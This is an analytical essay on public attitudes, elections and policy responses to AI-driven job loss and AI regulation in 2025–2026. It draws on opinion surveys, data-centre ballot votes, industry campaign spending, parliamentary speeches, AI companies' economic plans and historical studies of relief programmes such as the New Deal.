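Polls about AI companies often include questions about the people who run them. In November 2026, for example, the pollster YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The answers are weak evidence of who respondents think should make the rules, because someone may consider a chief executive dishonest and still think that the company's engineers understand its models better than any official does.

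For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed at random in whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, whether the rules were national or international, and whether they aimed at safety or innovation. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters to people without asking them directly.

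People chose proposals written by governments 2.9 percentage points more often than those written by technology firms. The gap was 4.6 points for AI in policing and 3.4 for AI in warfare. For AI in the workplace, where layoffs would happen, it was 0.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept more authority from companies at work because companies are the main users of AI there.

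People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government rules, people in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. People who trusted technology companies still leaned slightly towards government rules, but less than those who did not trust the companies.

Social position made a larger difference. People with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job favoured government over firms by 8.6 points more than people with none of these. Language models threaten many of these professionals' jobs. If layoffs made them lose faith in government, regulators would lose some of their strongest supporters.

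### Safety measures

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap in a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

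About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view. The parties disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

These answers seem encouraging for an alliance between labour and AI safety groups, but respondents rated each priority separately, so they could call both very important without choosing between them. Legislators with time for only one AI bill would have to choose, which is the situation Anton Leicht worries about. Respondents could also support "human control" without supporting any particular rule, such as licensing or testing before release.

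Support for regulation in general is high elsewhere too. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. In Germany, 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI, according to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which analysed telephone interviews held in June 2023 with 1,506 people, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal.

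In the conjoint experiment, the aim of a proposal mattered about four times as much as who wrote it. People chose proposals meant to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" about 56% of the time, and those meant to strengthen innovation about 44%. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

It is less clear what people meant by safety. Before choosing between proposals on AI in the workplace, they read a short introduction to its benefits and risks there. Some may therefore have counted lost jobs among the "AI harms" and voted for safety to protect jobs rather than to guard against dangerous systems. But the preference for safety was almost as strong for AI in policing and slightly stronger for AI in warfare, where jobs are not the obvious concern.

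The least popular combination was national, innovation-focused rules written by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this close to current American policy and warn that rules so far from what citizens want could undermine confidence in regulators. The warning is plausible, but their survey did not test it.

### Do people who worry about jobs want more rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated which kinds of people most want AI regulated. The table compares groups that are alike in the other measured characteristics, including country. The figures are differences in points on the seven-point scale, and asterisks mark those statistically distinguishable from zero.

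| Groups compared | Difference in support for regulating AI |
|---|---|
| See AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63* |
| High rather than low trust in government | +0.12 |
| High rather than low trust in technology firms | +0.13 |
| Professionals and managers, rather than people outside the labour force | −0.08 |
| Manual workers, rather than people outside the labour force | −0.09 |
| Aged 65 and over, rather than 18–34 | +0.60* |
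| High rather than low education | +0.66* |
| High rather than low income | +0.62* |

The first difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is large for a survey of this kind. Trust in government makes little or no difference. Allowing for sampling error, people with high trust could be between 0.03 points less and 0.28 points more supportive of regulation.

That fits the argument in *Regulation and Distrust* that people can want more rules while doubting the officials who would enforce them. If AI layoffs reduce trust in government, support for regulating AI might therefore not fall much. Lower trust could still change who people want in charge, since people who trusted their government more also had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules.

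The figures are less informative about job worries, because the question on risk was about human society in general. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret the lack of differences between occupations as a sign that concern about jobs is widespread. But the occupational groups are broad. A surgeon and a translator would probably both count as professionals, although AI threatens their jobs to very different degrees.

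The conjoint experiment offers a more direct clue. People who expected AI at work to affect them badly preferred safety over innovation more strongly than people who expected to benefit. Personal worry about work therefore seems to go with wanting protective rules, though that worry may be about surveillance by employers as well as layoffs.

The clearest job losses from AI so far have been among people in their early twenties, but adults under 35 supported regulation less than older adults did. Younger adults may use AI more and see more benefit in it, or they may not connect a shortage of entry-level jobs with the rules for AI companies.

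In the German study, Cremaschi and colleagues looked at job fears specifically. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each answer to the answers that help predict it. An algorithm draws the arrows from the data, within limits the researchers set. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in one answer another answer could account for. If everyone who named a particular fear wanted regulation and everyone else opposed it, that fear would account for 100% of the variation in support for regulation.

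Among people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, whether they named job loss or dehumanised work as a reason accounted for 0.0% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Opinions on whether the EU's planned rules were strict enough accounted for 57%, and voting intentions for 21%. In the whole sample, support was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else, including non-voters.

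In Germany in 2023, about nine in ten people wanted AI regulation, whether or not they mentioned jobs. This is mainly evidence against the simple claim that support for AI rules depends on job fears, and it does not prove that those fears are irrelevant. Support was so high that there was little variation left to explain. The measure of fear was also crude, since interviewers asked an open question and recorded which themes people mentioned. Someone terrified of losing a job could have mentioned only deepfakes. The interviews also took place seven months after ChatGPT came out, when AI had displaced few people.

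### Do people who worry about jobs distrust the system?

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on this question. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, which employs Jacobs and builds AI models, supported the survey.

Only UK participants were asked how far they agreed that the economic and political system is "rigged to serve the rich and powerful". This comes closer to measuring a loss of diffuse support than a question about one government's performance would, though it is not about regulators. Jacobs compared the answers with how likely participants thought it was that AI would replace their own job within ten years, and with whether they expected AI to improve or harm the number and quality of jobs in their industry.

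Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. The table shows the change in agreement that the system is rigged, in standard deviations, when an expectation rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| What the worker values most | Expects AI to replace own job | Expects AI to harm jobs in own industry |
|---|---|---|
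| Pay and benefits | +0.03 | +0.21* |
| Purpose and learning | +0.01 | +0.23* |
| Contact with colleagues | +0.03 | +0.15* |
| Status and recognition | +0.01 | +0.30* |

Expecting harm to the industry was linked to a stronger belief that the system is rigged, but expecting to be replaced had no visible link to that belief. The increase of 0.21 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. For comparison, in the analysis of people's own jobs, those in the top third of household incomes scored 0.31 standard deviations lower than those in the bottom third. Jacobs emphasises that the link was strongest among workers who value status and purpose, but the differences between the four groups are small enough to be due to chance.

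The desire to tear down political institutions followed a similar but weaker pattern. It had no clear link to people's expectations for their own jobs. Greater pessimism about the industry went with an increase in this desire of 0.14 standard deviations among workers who value purpose, 0.10 among those who value pay, and none among those who value status.

The prospect of losing one's own job matters less than the prospects of an industry, partly because many people who expect AI to replace their job do not see this as bad news. Among workers who expected to be replaced, 44–54% of those who mainly valued something other than pay thought AI would increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23% of those who valued pay most. Some may expect to move to a better job, and others may just be enthusiastic about what AI can do. People who expected to be replaced were also somewhat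 more positive about AI's effect on politics.

Surveys that ask only whether AI will take someone's job may group fearful and optimistic respondents together. For example, the 20% average risk that American workers reported to Hartley and colleagues is an estimate of probability and doesn't necessarily measure distress.

The pattern also fits the "mecro" theory that people judge the economy by what happens to others like them. A bookkeeper who is confident of finding another job may still be angry to see the profession disappear. If so, trust could fall even among people whose own prospects are good.

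Across the four countries, greater pessimism about the industry went with 18% lower odds of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party among workers who value purpose, and 13% lower odds among those who value status. It had no clear link to voting intentions in the other two groups. In the UK, pessimists who valued pay or purpose also supported redistribution more. Robots increased support for right-wing or populist parties in western Europe, but in 2026 AI had not yet displaced most of these workers, and some parties had barely discussed it.

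### Which came first, worry or distrust

Jacobs acknowledges that these links could run either way. People who already think the system is rigged may assume that AI will serve the rich at workers' expense. Distrust also came before worry in Haugsgjerd and Kumlin's Norwegian panel.

A third possibility is that general gloominess leads people both to be pessimistic about industry jobs and to believe the system is rigged. If gloominess had a correlation of 0.46 with each answer, the two answers would have a correlation of about 0.21 with each other (0.46 × 0.46), even if neither affected the other. Jacobs found a link of that size among workers who value pay.

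General gloominess is not a complete explanation, though. If it affected every answer, people who expected AI to take their own jobs should also have been more likely to call the system rigged, and they were not. But gloominess may have less effect on answers to the question about their own jobs, which asked how likely an event was, than on answers to the question about the industry, which asked whether AI's effects would be good or bad.

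To find out whether job loss or distrust comes first, researchers would need a panel study that starts before AI affects the workers' occupations and asks about trust in particular oversight bodies as well as in government.

### How firmly people hold these opinions

People often give opinions on AI rules they know little about. About 23% of the Germans whom Cremaschi and colleagues studied had heard of the EU's planned regulation of AI, but only 8% declined to judge it. About 49% called it appropriate, 32% not strict enough and 11% too strict. Even if the interviewers described the plan first, most people were giving an opinion they had just formed. Their opinion of the plan was nevertheless the best predictor of whether they wanted any legal requirements.

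In the conjoint experiment, people chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, although the order was random. That 11.6-point gap is almost as large as the 12.5-point advantage of safety over innovation. It suggests that many choices were close to random, but it does not bias the results, because safety was equally likely to appear first or second. About 39% of participants also failed a demanding attention check. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably hid some real preferences rather than creating false ones.

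Preferences about who should write the rules were especially weak. Participants considered the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. Compared with the first topic, their preference for government over technology firms was about 4 points stronger on the second and about 3 points stronger on the third. Since the preference averaged only 2.9 points, it must have been roughly half a point on the first topic. By contrast, the preference for safety did not change reliably with the order.

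A few minutes of thinking about AI in different settings was therefore enough to make people favour public authority more. A long public debate about layoffs might do the same, but it could also push people the other way if they blamed the government. The desire for safety looks more stable, although the AP-NORC poll shows that it is easy to endorse. Answering a pollster also takes much less commitment than acting, and few participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment actually signed the petitions.

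## What voters, legislators and AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026, communities in ten US states voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and almost all of them chose limits. Their reasons seem to have had little to do with jobs.

### The data-centre votes

Voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November and in all six held earlier in the year, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. On 3 November, they approved 27 measures against data centres, including five outright bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds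 of development.

These towns are not representative of the country. Ohio had 21 of the contests and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Campaigners also tend to force votes where they expect to win, but that cannot explain the whole result, because all 13 measures in favour of data centres failed too. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

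Some of the votes took decisions away from local officials. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that would use more than a set amount of land, water or power, with the power limit at 20 megawatts. In Ashville, Ohio, voters threw out the terms that were guiding the village's negotiations with a data-centre company. Votes like these are about as close as an election comes to recording distrust of an overseer, but they seem to reflect a loss of specific support, because people who vote to overrule their council still expect their votes to count.

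### Why people voted against data centres

Journalists and pollsters disagree about how to interpret the votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, treats them as part of a backlash against AI that also helped Democrats win control of Congress. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, interprets them as anger over utility costs and pollution. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Andrew Hall thinks the commentator Matthew Yglesias makes a good argument for a third possibility, that people object to any large building project near their homes.

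The strongest evidence against the first reading comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. People can want tougher rules for an industry without basing their vote on it. Some people who named the cost of living may also have been thinking of their electricity bills.

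Local objections do not explain all of the opposition to data centres either. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones, though most of them cannot have had one planned next door. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes, which is unusual on American ballots in 2026.

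I think people opposed data centres mainly because of utility bills, water and land, and that dislike of AI made them less willing to put up with these problems. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters ask who would benefit from a fast-changing economy, and thought they were angrier about losing control than about any one thing AI had done. This resembles the resentment Hall expects people to feel towards the winners of a boom without jobs, but it is much vaguer than a complaint about layoffs.

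Hall predicts that a backlash won't come until unemployment rises by two points. The votes seem to conflict with this, because a ban on data centres is the kind of concrete demand Hall has in mind, yet unemployment was about 4%. Either a backlash can start without job losses, or these votes were mainly about something else. The 1% figure favours the second explanation.

### The industry's campaign money

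AI companies and their investors also took part in the election, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

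The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

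In November the network also lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". The cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to stop Brown, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

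The cryptocurrency and AI industries together backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of their money came from cryptocurrency firms. Democrats also did well across the country, gaining a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those Public First supported. A national swing against the president's party explains these results at least as well as anger at AI does.

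Bell and Korinek worry that a richer AI industry will be able to block the rules that voters want. The midterms are mild evidence against this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the money may still gain influence without deciding close races. Leading the Future put most of its $10 million for the general election into safe seats, where the winners may remember its help. The industry had also already received much of what it wanted from the president. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Schneier on Security, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, 2026).

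### What legislators proposed

Parliaments have started to discuss AI and jobs, though mostly to encourage the use of AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyses 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI to work, and labelled what each speaker expected AI to do and wanted the state to do. On a test set of 538 speeches, the model agreed with a human reader 97.8% of the time about which ones concerned AI and work.

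| What speakers wanted | Share of all responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Help firms and the state adopt AI | 55.2% | Investment, infrastructure, support for firms |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% | Workers' rights, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes |
| Train people | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning |
| Compensate people | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

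Among the proposals for regulation, the largest group (36%) concerned copyright, the media and creative work, while 27% concerned safeguards against displacement. Rules to protect jobs therefore made up about 6% of all responses (0.218 × 0.272).

The parties disagree most about whether AI is a danger to workers. Among speeches that took a position, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat, while 80–86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising because Anelli and colleagues found that western European workers exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. Someone who turned to the radical right after losing a job to AI would, for now, be voting for a party that mostly describes AI as an opportunity.

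Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more enthusiastic about AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology. If AI causes layoffs, many governments will be on record as having promoted it, which could make it easier for opposition parties to blame them. However, parties expressed these positions in speeches, not laws, and Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible displacement could change them quickly.

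American state legislators have been more cautious than the speeches in Congress might suggest. In the bills Hall collected, Democrats mostly tried to limit surveillance and automated decisions at work, and Republicans mostly wanted data on AI's effect on jobs and better workforce planning. New York went a little further in March 2025, when it began asking employers who file mass layoff notices whether automation was a reason, though none said yes in the first months.

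Members of Congress have proposed larger steps:

- **Layoff reporting.** In November 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a Senate bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter.
- **Taxes.** In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report which warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. It recommended a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.
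- **Moratoria.** Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez then announced a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of new AI data centres nationwide.

Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities. The reporting bill has the broadest political appeal, since Hawley and Warner come from different parties and Hall's Republican state legislators want the same kind of data. But New York's experience suggests that employers will rarely volunteer that AI was the reason for a layoff. Mamo similarly argued that rules on AI layoffs would be hard to enforce because it is hard to identify when automation caused a job loss.

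An official register that records almost no AI layoffs could itself damage trust if it contradicts the experience of workers who saw software take over their tasks.

### The companies' plans

The most ambitious plans for displaced workers have come from the companies building AI. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety. The economic ideas include a national investment fund that pays every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, higher taxes on capital, and a formal say for workers in how employers use AI. OpenAI also suggests expanding cash support, training and wage insurance automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. The safety ideas include audits of the most capable models, plans for containing a dangerous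 one, and a system for reporting incidents.

OpenAI listed broad ideas without setting tax rates or thresholds, and called them "intentionally early and exploratory". It had received more than 400 responses by June, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework*, which the company published in June, is more specific. Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals by how high unemployment rises:

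| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, partly funded with shares in AI companies; insurance against lower pay in a new job; tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy workers |
| About 10% | Unemployment benefits that last longer automatically; payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job; rules and incentives for firms to manage the pace of displacement |
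| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support for a large share of the workforce. Possible sources of money include a higher capital gains tax and a levy on AI use, but Anthropic does not yet recommend any |

Anthropic supports government rules on how fast firms replace workers, which is unusual for an AI company because slower replacement would mean fewer sales. It insists that the rules apply to every firm, since one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the rest. It also asks the government to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models and what happens to the workforce.

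The plan's weakness is that it relies on the unemployment rate to trigger help. If severe disruption mainly causes people to stop looking for work, as the forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues imply, millions could leave the workforce while the unemployment rate stayed in the plan's lowest tier. Anthropic also tells governments to watch participation and wages, but it gives no numbers for them. Its payments for people who cannot find a first job also start only at 10% unemployment, although young people in exposed occupations are the group that AI already seems to have affected. If Hall is right about the two-point threshold, the public would turn punitive at around 6% unemployment, long before most of the help arrived.

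*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by economists at Google DeepMind, compares eleven policies but does not propose a plan. Its criteria include how much each policy would strengthen people's agency and democratic power.

### Can the companies write the social contract?

Hall thinks these efforts will fail, however good the ideas are. Hall's May 2026 essay responds to OpenAI's paper and an earlier one by Anthropic, but its three objections apply equally to the June framework.

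One objection to the companies' plans is that Americans have won their major social contracts through conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikers, a mass movement for old-age pensions and the populist senator Huey Long. Another objection concerns legitimacy, because the companies responsible for the disruption have an interest in keeping their position after it. The public will therefore treat their plans as an opening offer from one side of a negotiation that has not begun. Hall calls this approach "enlightened absolutism applied to economic policy". A third objection is that the plans offer too little. Politicians on the populist left already demand more to deal with rents and grocery prices, and after mass layoffs they would demand far more.

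Some critics of OpenAI's paper question the company's motives. Salvaggio (2026) treats the paper as self-promotion in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things.

The best reply is that writing a plan is different from imposing one, as Hall's own example shows. Roosevelt's advisers were not strikers or pensioners, and the New Deal gained its legitimacy from the movements that forced it through and the Congress that passed it. If unions and voters took OpenAI's proposed wealth fund, tripled it and made Congress enact it, few people would care who first suggested it. Hall also concedes that governments in a crisis reach for whatever ideas are available, which is a reason to have more of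 them. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* adds that public bodies had produced nothing as comprehensive. That was a fair point in April, but independent researchers have since published their own plans, including Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) in June and Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) in November.

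A little evidence suggests that the public minds less than Hall supposes. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people barely cared whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules for AI at work. But those respondents had not lost their jobs to the firms. A survey experiment could test the objection more directly by describing the same compensation plan to everyone, but telling some respondents that it came from an AI company, others that it came from a union, and others that it came from Congress.

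I find the reply convincing about ideas but much less convincing about promises. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* recommends that lawmakers hold OpenAI to its stated values, but a list of ideas gives them nothing to enforce. East Germans learned in the 1990s that a pledge of jobs means little when nobody can enforce it. The promises are also harder to believe because, while OpenAI was calling for audits and incident reports, Brockman was among the largest donors to a network that campaigns for light regulation.

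In July 2026 OpenAI offered to give 5% of its shares to the US government to win the Trump administration's support, according to УНН's *OpenAI пропонує передати адміністрації Трампа 5% акцій* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on the Financial Times. Citizens might gain from such a stake, but it could directly weaken the government's oversight of AI. A government that owned part of OpenAI could lose money when its regulators held up a product, and people who already suspected that the regulators served the industry would have more reason to think so.

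Hall would prefer that the companies work on measurement and on commitments to share profits only if unemployment passes an agreed level. OpenAI's expanding safety nets and Anthropic's tiers are both versions of the second idea, so the companies are closer to Hall than the essay suggests, though neither has bound itself to pay anything.

### Have job concerns helped or hurt safety measures?

Optimists expect worries about jobs to bring safety advocates new allies, while Anton Leicht expects those worries to crowd out safety. Several events in 2025 and 2026 fit the optimists' view, and there were only hints of the crowding out that Leicht expects.

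Unions and AI safety groups won their largest joint victory in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Child-safety campaigners and many state officials also opposed the ban, because it threatened laws that each of them cared about. Groups can form such an alliance without agreeing on what the laws should say. In December, Trump issued an order that pursued a similar aim to the ban's without going through Congress.

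Agreeing on new rules is harder, but some proposals address both job loss and AI safety. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced AI systems to a federal testing programme before release. The bill lists harm to labour markets and loss of human control among the dangers to test for. The declaration that unions, Sanders, Steve Bannon and safety advocates endorsed in 2026 also covers both concerns, but is broader and vaguer. In the week after the midterms, a group called Open Frontier proposed a federal framework that combines AI safeguards with measures to widen access to work, as EconoTimes' *Open Frontier Proposes Federal AI Plan to Expand Work Access* (2026) reports.

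AI safety measures can also succeed politically without being tied to jobs. In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's law on AI safety plans and incident reports. Two weeks later he vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. Concern about jobs therefore does not always carry more political weight than concern about safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a race for the state Senate in June 2026 after resisting White House pressure to drop a bill on AI transparency.

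The parliamentary speeches allow a rough test of Leicht's argument that work will take over the debate on AI. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of speeches on AI that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, which fits that argument. But speeches on AI also became more common overall, rising from 1.06% to 1.70% of everything said, so those that didn't concern work still grew from about 0.87% to 1.13% of everything said.

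| Share of all parliamentary speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI and everything else | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Work's share tripled, and the other AI topics grew too, so talk about jobs has so far added to the debate more than it has displaced other subjects. However, the second row covers far more than safety, including deepfakes and defence, and its keyword search also caught some speeches that were not really about AI.

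The stronger hint of displacement comes from the data centres. In 2026 the public's most effective action against the AI industry was a set of local building restrictions, which don't require testing of any existing model and may only move construction to another county. Local bans could slow the industry a little if they spread, which some safety advocates would welcome. But a candidate like Brown can now win votes by attacking data centres without taking a position on testing or incident reporting.

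None of this has yet happened under the conditions Leicht has in mind, in which millions of people have lost work and legislators have time for only one AI bill. At a discussion of the midterms that Mills reports, Mamo said young union members in Michigan were afraid for careers they had just begun. Mamo could offer them little beyond training and perhaps some rules on layoffs. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted a federal agency to test AI systems before release. Neither proposed a law that would both help workers and have AI systems tested.

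## Evaluations of income support and public jobs

Governments have often tried to make up for lost work with money or public jobs. Researchers have studied how some of these programmes affected people's loyalties as well as their incomes. The results are mostly encouraging, but only the evaluations in Uruguay and Finland included questions about trust in political institutions.

| Programme | What it gave | What researchers measured |
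|---|---|---|
| New Deal, United States, 1933–39 | Relief jobs, farm payments, mortgage help, pensions | War bonds, volunteering and medals in the Second World War |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance, United States, 2000–04 | Training and income support for workers hurt by foreign competition | Votes for president |
| PANES, Uruguay, 2005–07 | Monthly cash and a food card for poor households | Support for the government, confidence in institutions |
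| Basic income trial, Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month, without conditions, for 2,000 unemployed people | Trust in people, politicians and courts |
| Job guarantee, Marienthal, 2020–24 | A job for every long-term unemployed resident who wanted one | Well-being, trust in people |
| Job retention, four European countries, 2020 | Most of the wages of workers whose firms had no work for them | Support for helping the unemployed |

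### Relief spending and wartime loyalty

The New Deal was President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, in which unemployment reached 25%. Before 1933 most Americans had dealt with the federal government only through the post office. By 1939 the federal government was the country's largest employer. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) gave jobs to unemployed people, another agency paid farmers, and a third refinanced about a million mortgages that were close to foreclosure.

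Regular opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s, so nobody can compare Americans' trust in government before and after the New Deal. Caprettini and Voth (2023), in *New Deal, New Patriots*, instead studied costly things that people chose to do for their country during the Second World War:

- **War bonds.** Buyers locked up their money for ten years at 2.9% interest, about half of what investors would normally want for an asset they cannot easily sell. About 95% of buyers told Treasury researchers that they had bought bonds for patriotic reasons.
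- **Volunteering.** About 1.1 million men volunteered for the Army before it stopped taking volunteers in December 1942. Their serial numbers began with 1, while those of drafted men began with 3.
- **Medals.** The researchers counted five awards for bravery, some of which often went to men who had died earning them.

Caprettini and Voth compared about 3,000 counties, each only with others in the same state, and adjusted for unemployment, farm income, past votes for the Democrats and other differences. Where New Deal grants per person were twice as high, people bought about 19% more war bonds, 8% more of them volunteered and 16% more won medals. The medal estimate is the least certain. A county at the 75th percentile for grants had only 6 to 15 more volunteers than one at the 25th, while the typical county had 176.

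The researchers could not tell from county figures whether the volunteers were the people who had received help, so they linked Army records to the 1940 census, which recorded who worked for the WPA. They analysed about 12 million men of military age. Among those without a high school diploma, WPA workers were about a third more likely to volunteer than other men.

WPA workers were also poorer and less educated than other men, so Caprettini and Voth compared them with men whose recorded characteristics were nearly identical. Joseph Hazard and Nathaniel Nernitte, for example, were both 21, white and unmarried, lived in St Louis, and had earned $350 as labourers in 1939. Hazard worked for the WPA and volunteered three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Nernitte was self-employed and never volunteered. Across the whole sample, the difference in volunteering was about as large after matching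 as before.

A lack of better jobs probably does not explain why relief workers joined the Army at higher rates, since unemployed men without relief work did not. It also cannot explain why people in counties with more relief bought more war bonds.

### Did loyal places receive more money?

The Roosevelt administration distributed some of the relief money for political reasons, and patriotic counties might have received more. Caprettini and Voth dealt with this partly by adjusting for how many men in each county volunteered and won medals in the First World War, so their results describe a change in loyalty between the wars. But a county could have become more patriotic in the 1920s for reasons unrelated to relief.

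For a stronger test, they used two reasons a county might receive more farm support that had nothing to do with its loyalty. Farm agencies sent more help to counties hit by severe drought in the 1930s, and counties also received more if their member of Congress had served for a long time on the House Agriculture Committee. The researchers then considered only the differences in farm support that drought and committee service could predict, much as they had used soil to predict where English farmers bought threshing machines.

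By this method, 10% more farm support led people to buy about 4% more war bonds. Doubling the support raised volunteering by about a third and the number of medals by slightly more.

Caprettini and Voth checked in two ways whether drought alone made communities more public-spirited. Droughts between 1897 and 1932, when the federal government gave farmers little help, did not predict patriotism in either war. In the tenth of counties that received the least farm support in the 1930s, droughts did not predict more patriotism either, though estimates for so few counties are imprecise. The federal money itself therefore probably increased loyalty, at least among farmers whom the government rescued from a disaster.

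Farm support also put many hired labourers out of work, because the government paid farmers to leave land unplanted. Where farm support was higher, farm owners volunteered more and farmhands markedly less.

This may be the most useful finding for AI policy, since many legislators want to help firms adopt AI. Subsidies for adoption could increase loyalty among business owners and reduce it among the workers they replace, and the national average might not change.

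### Who gets the credit

Help for displaced workers could make them grateful to the politicians in power without increasing their trust in the institutions that outlast those politicians. David Easton called the first kind of support "specific" and the second "diffuse."

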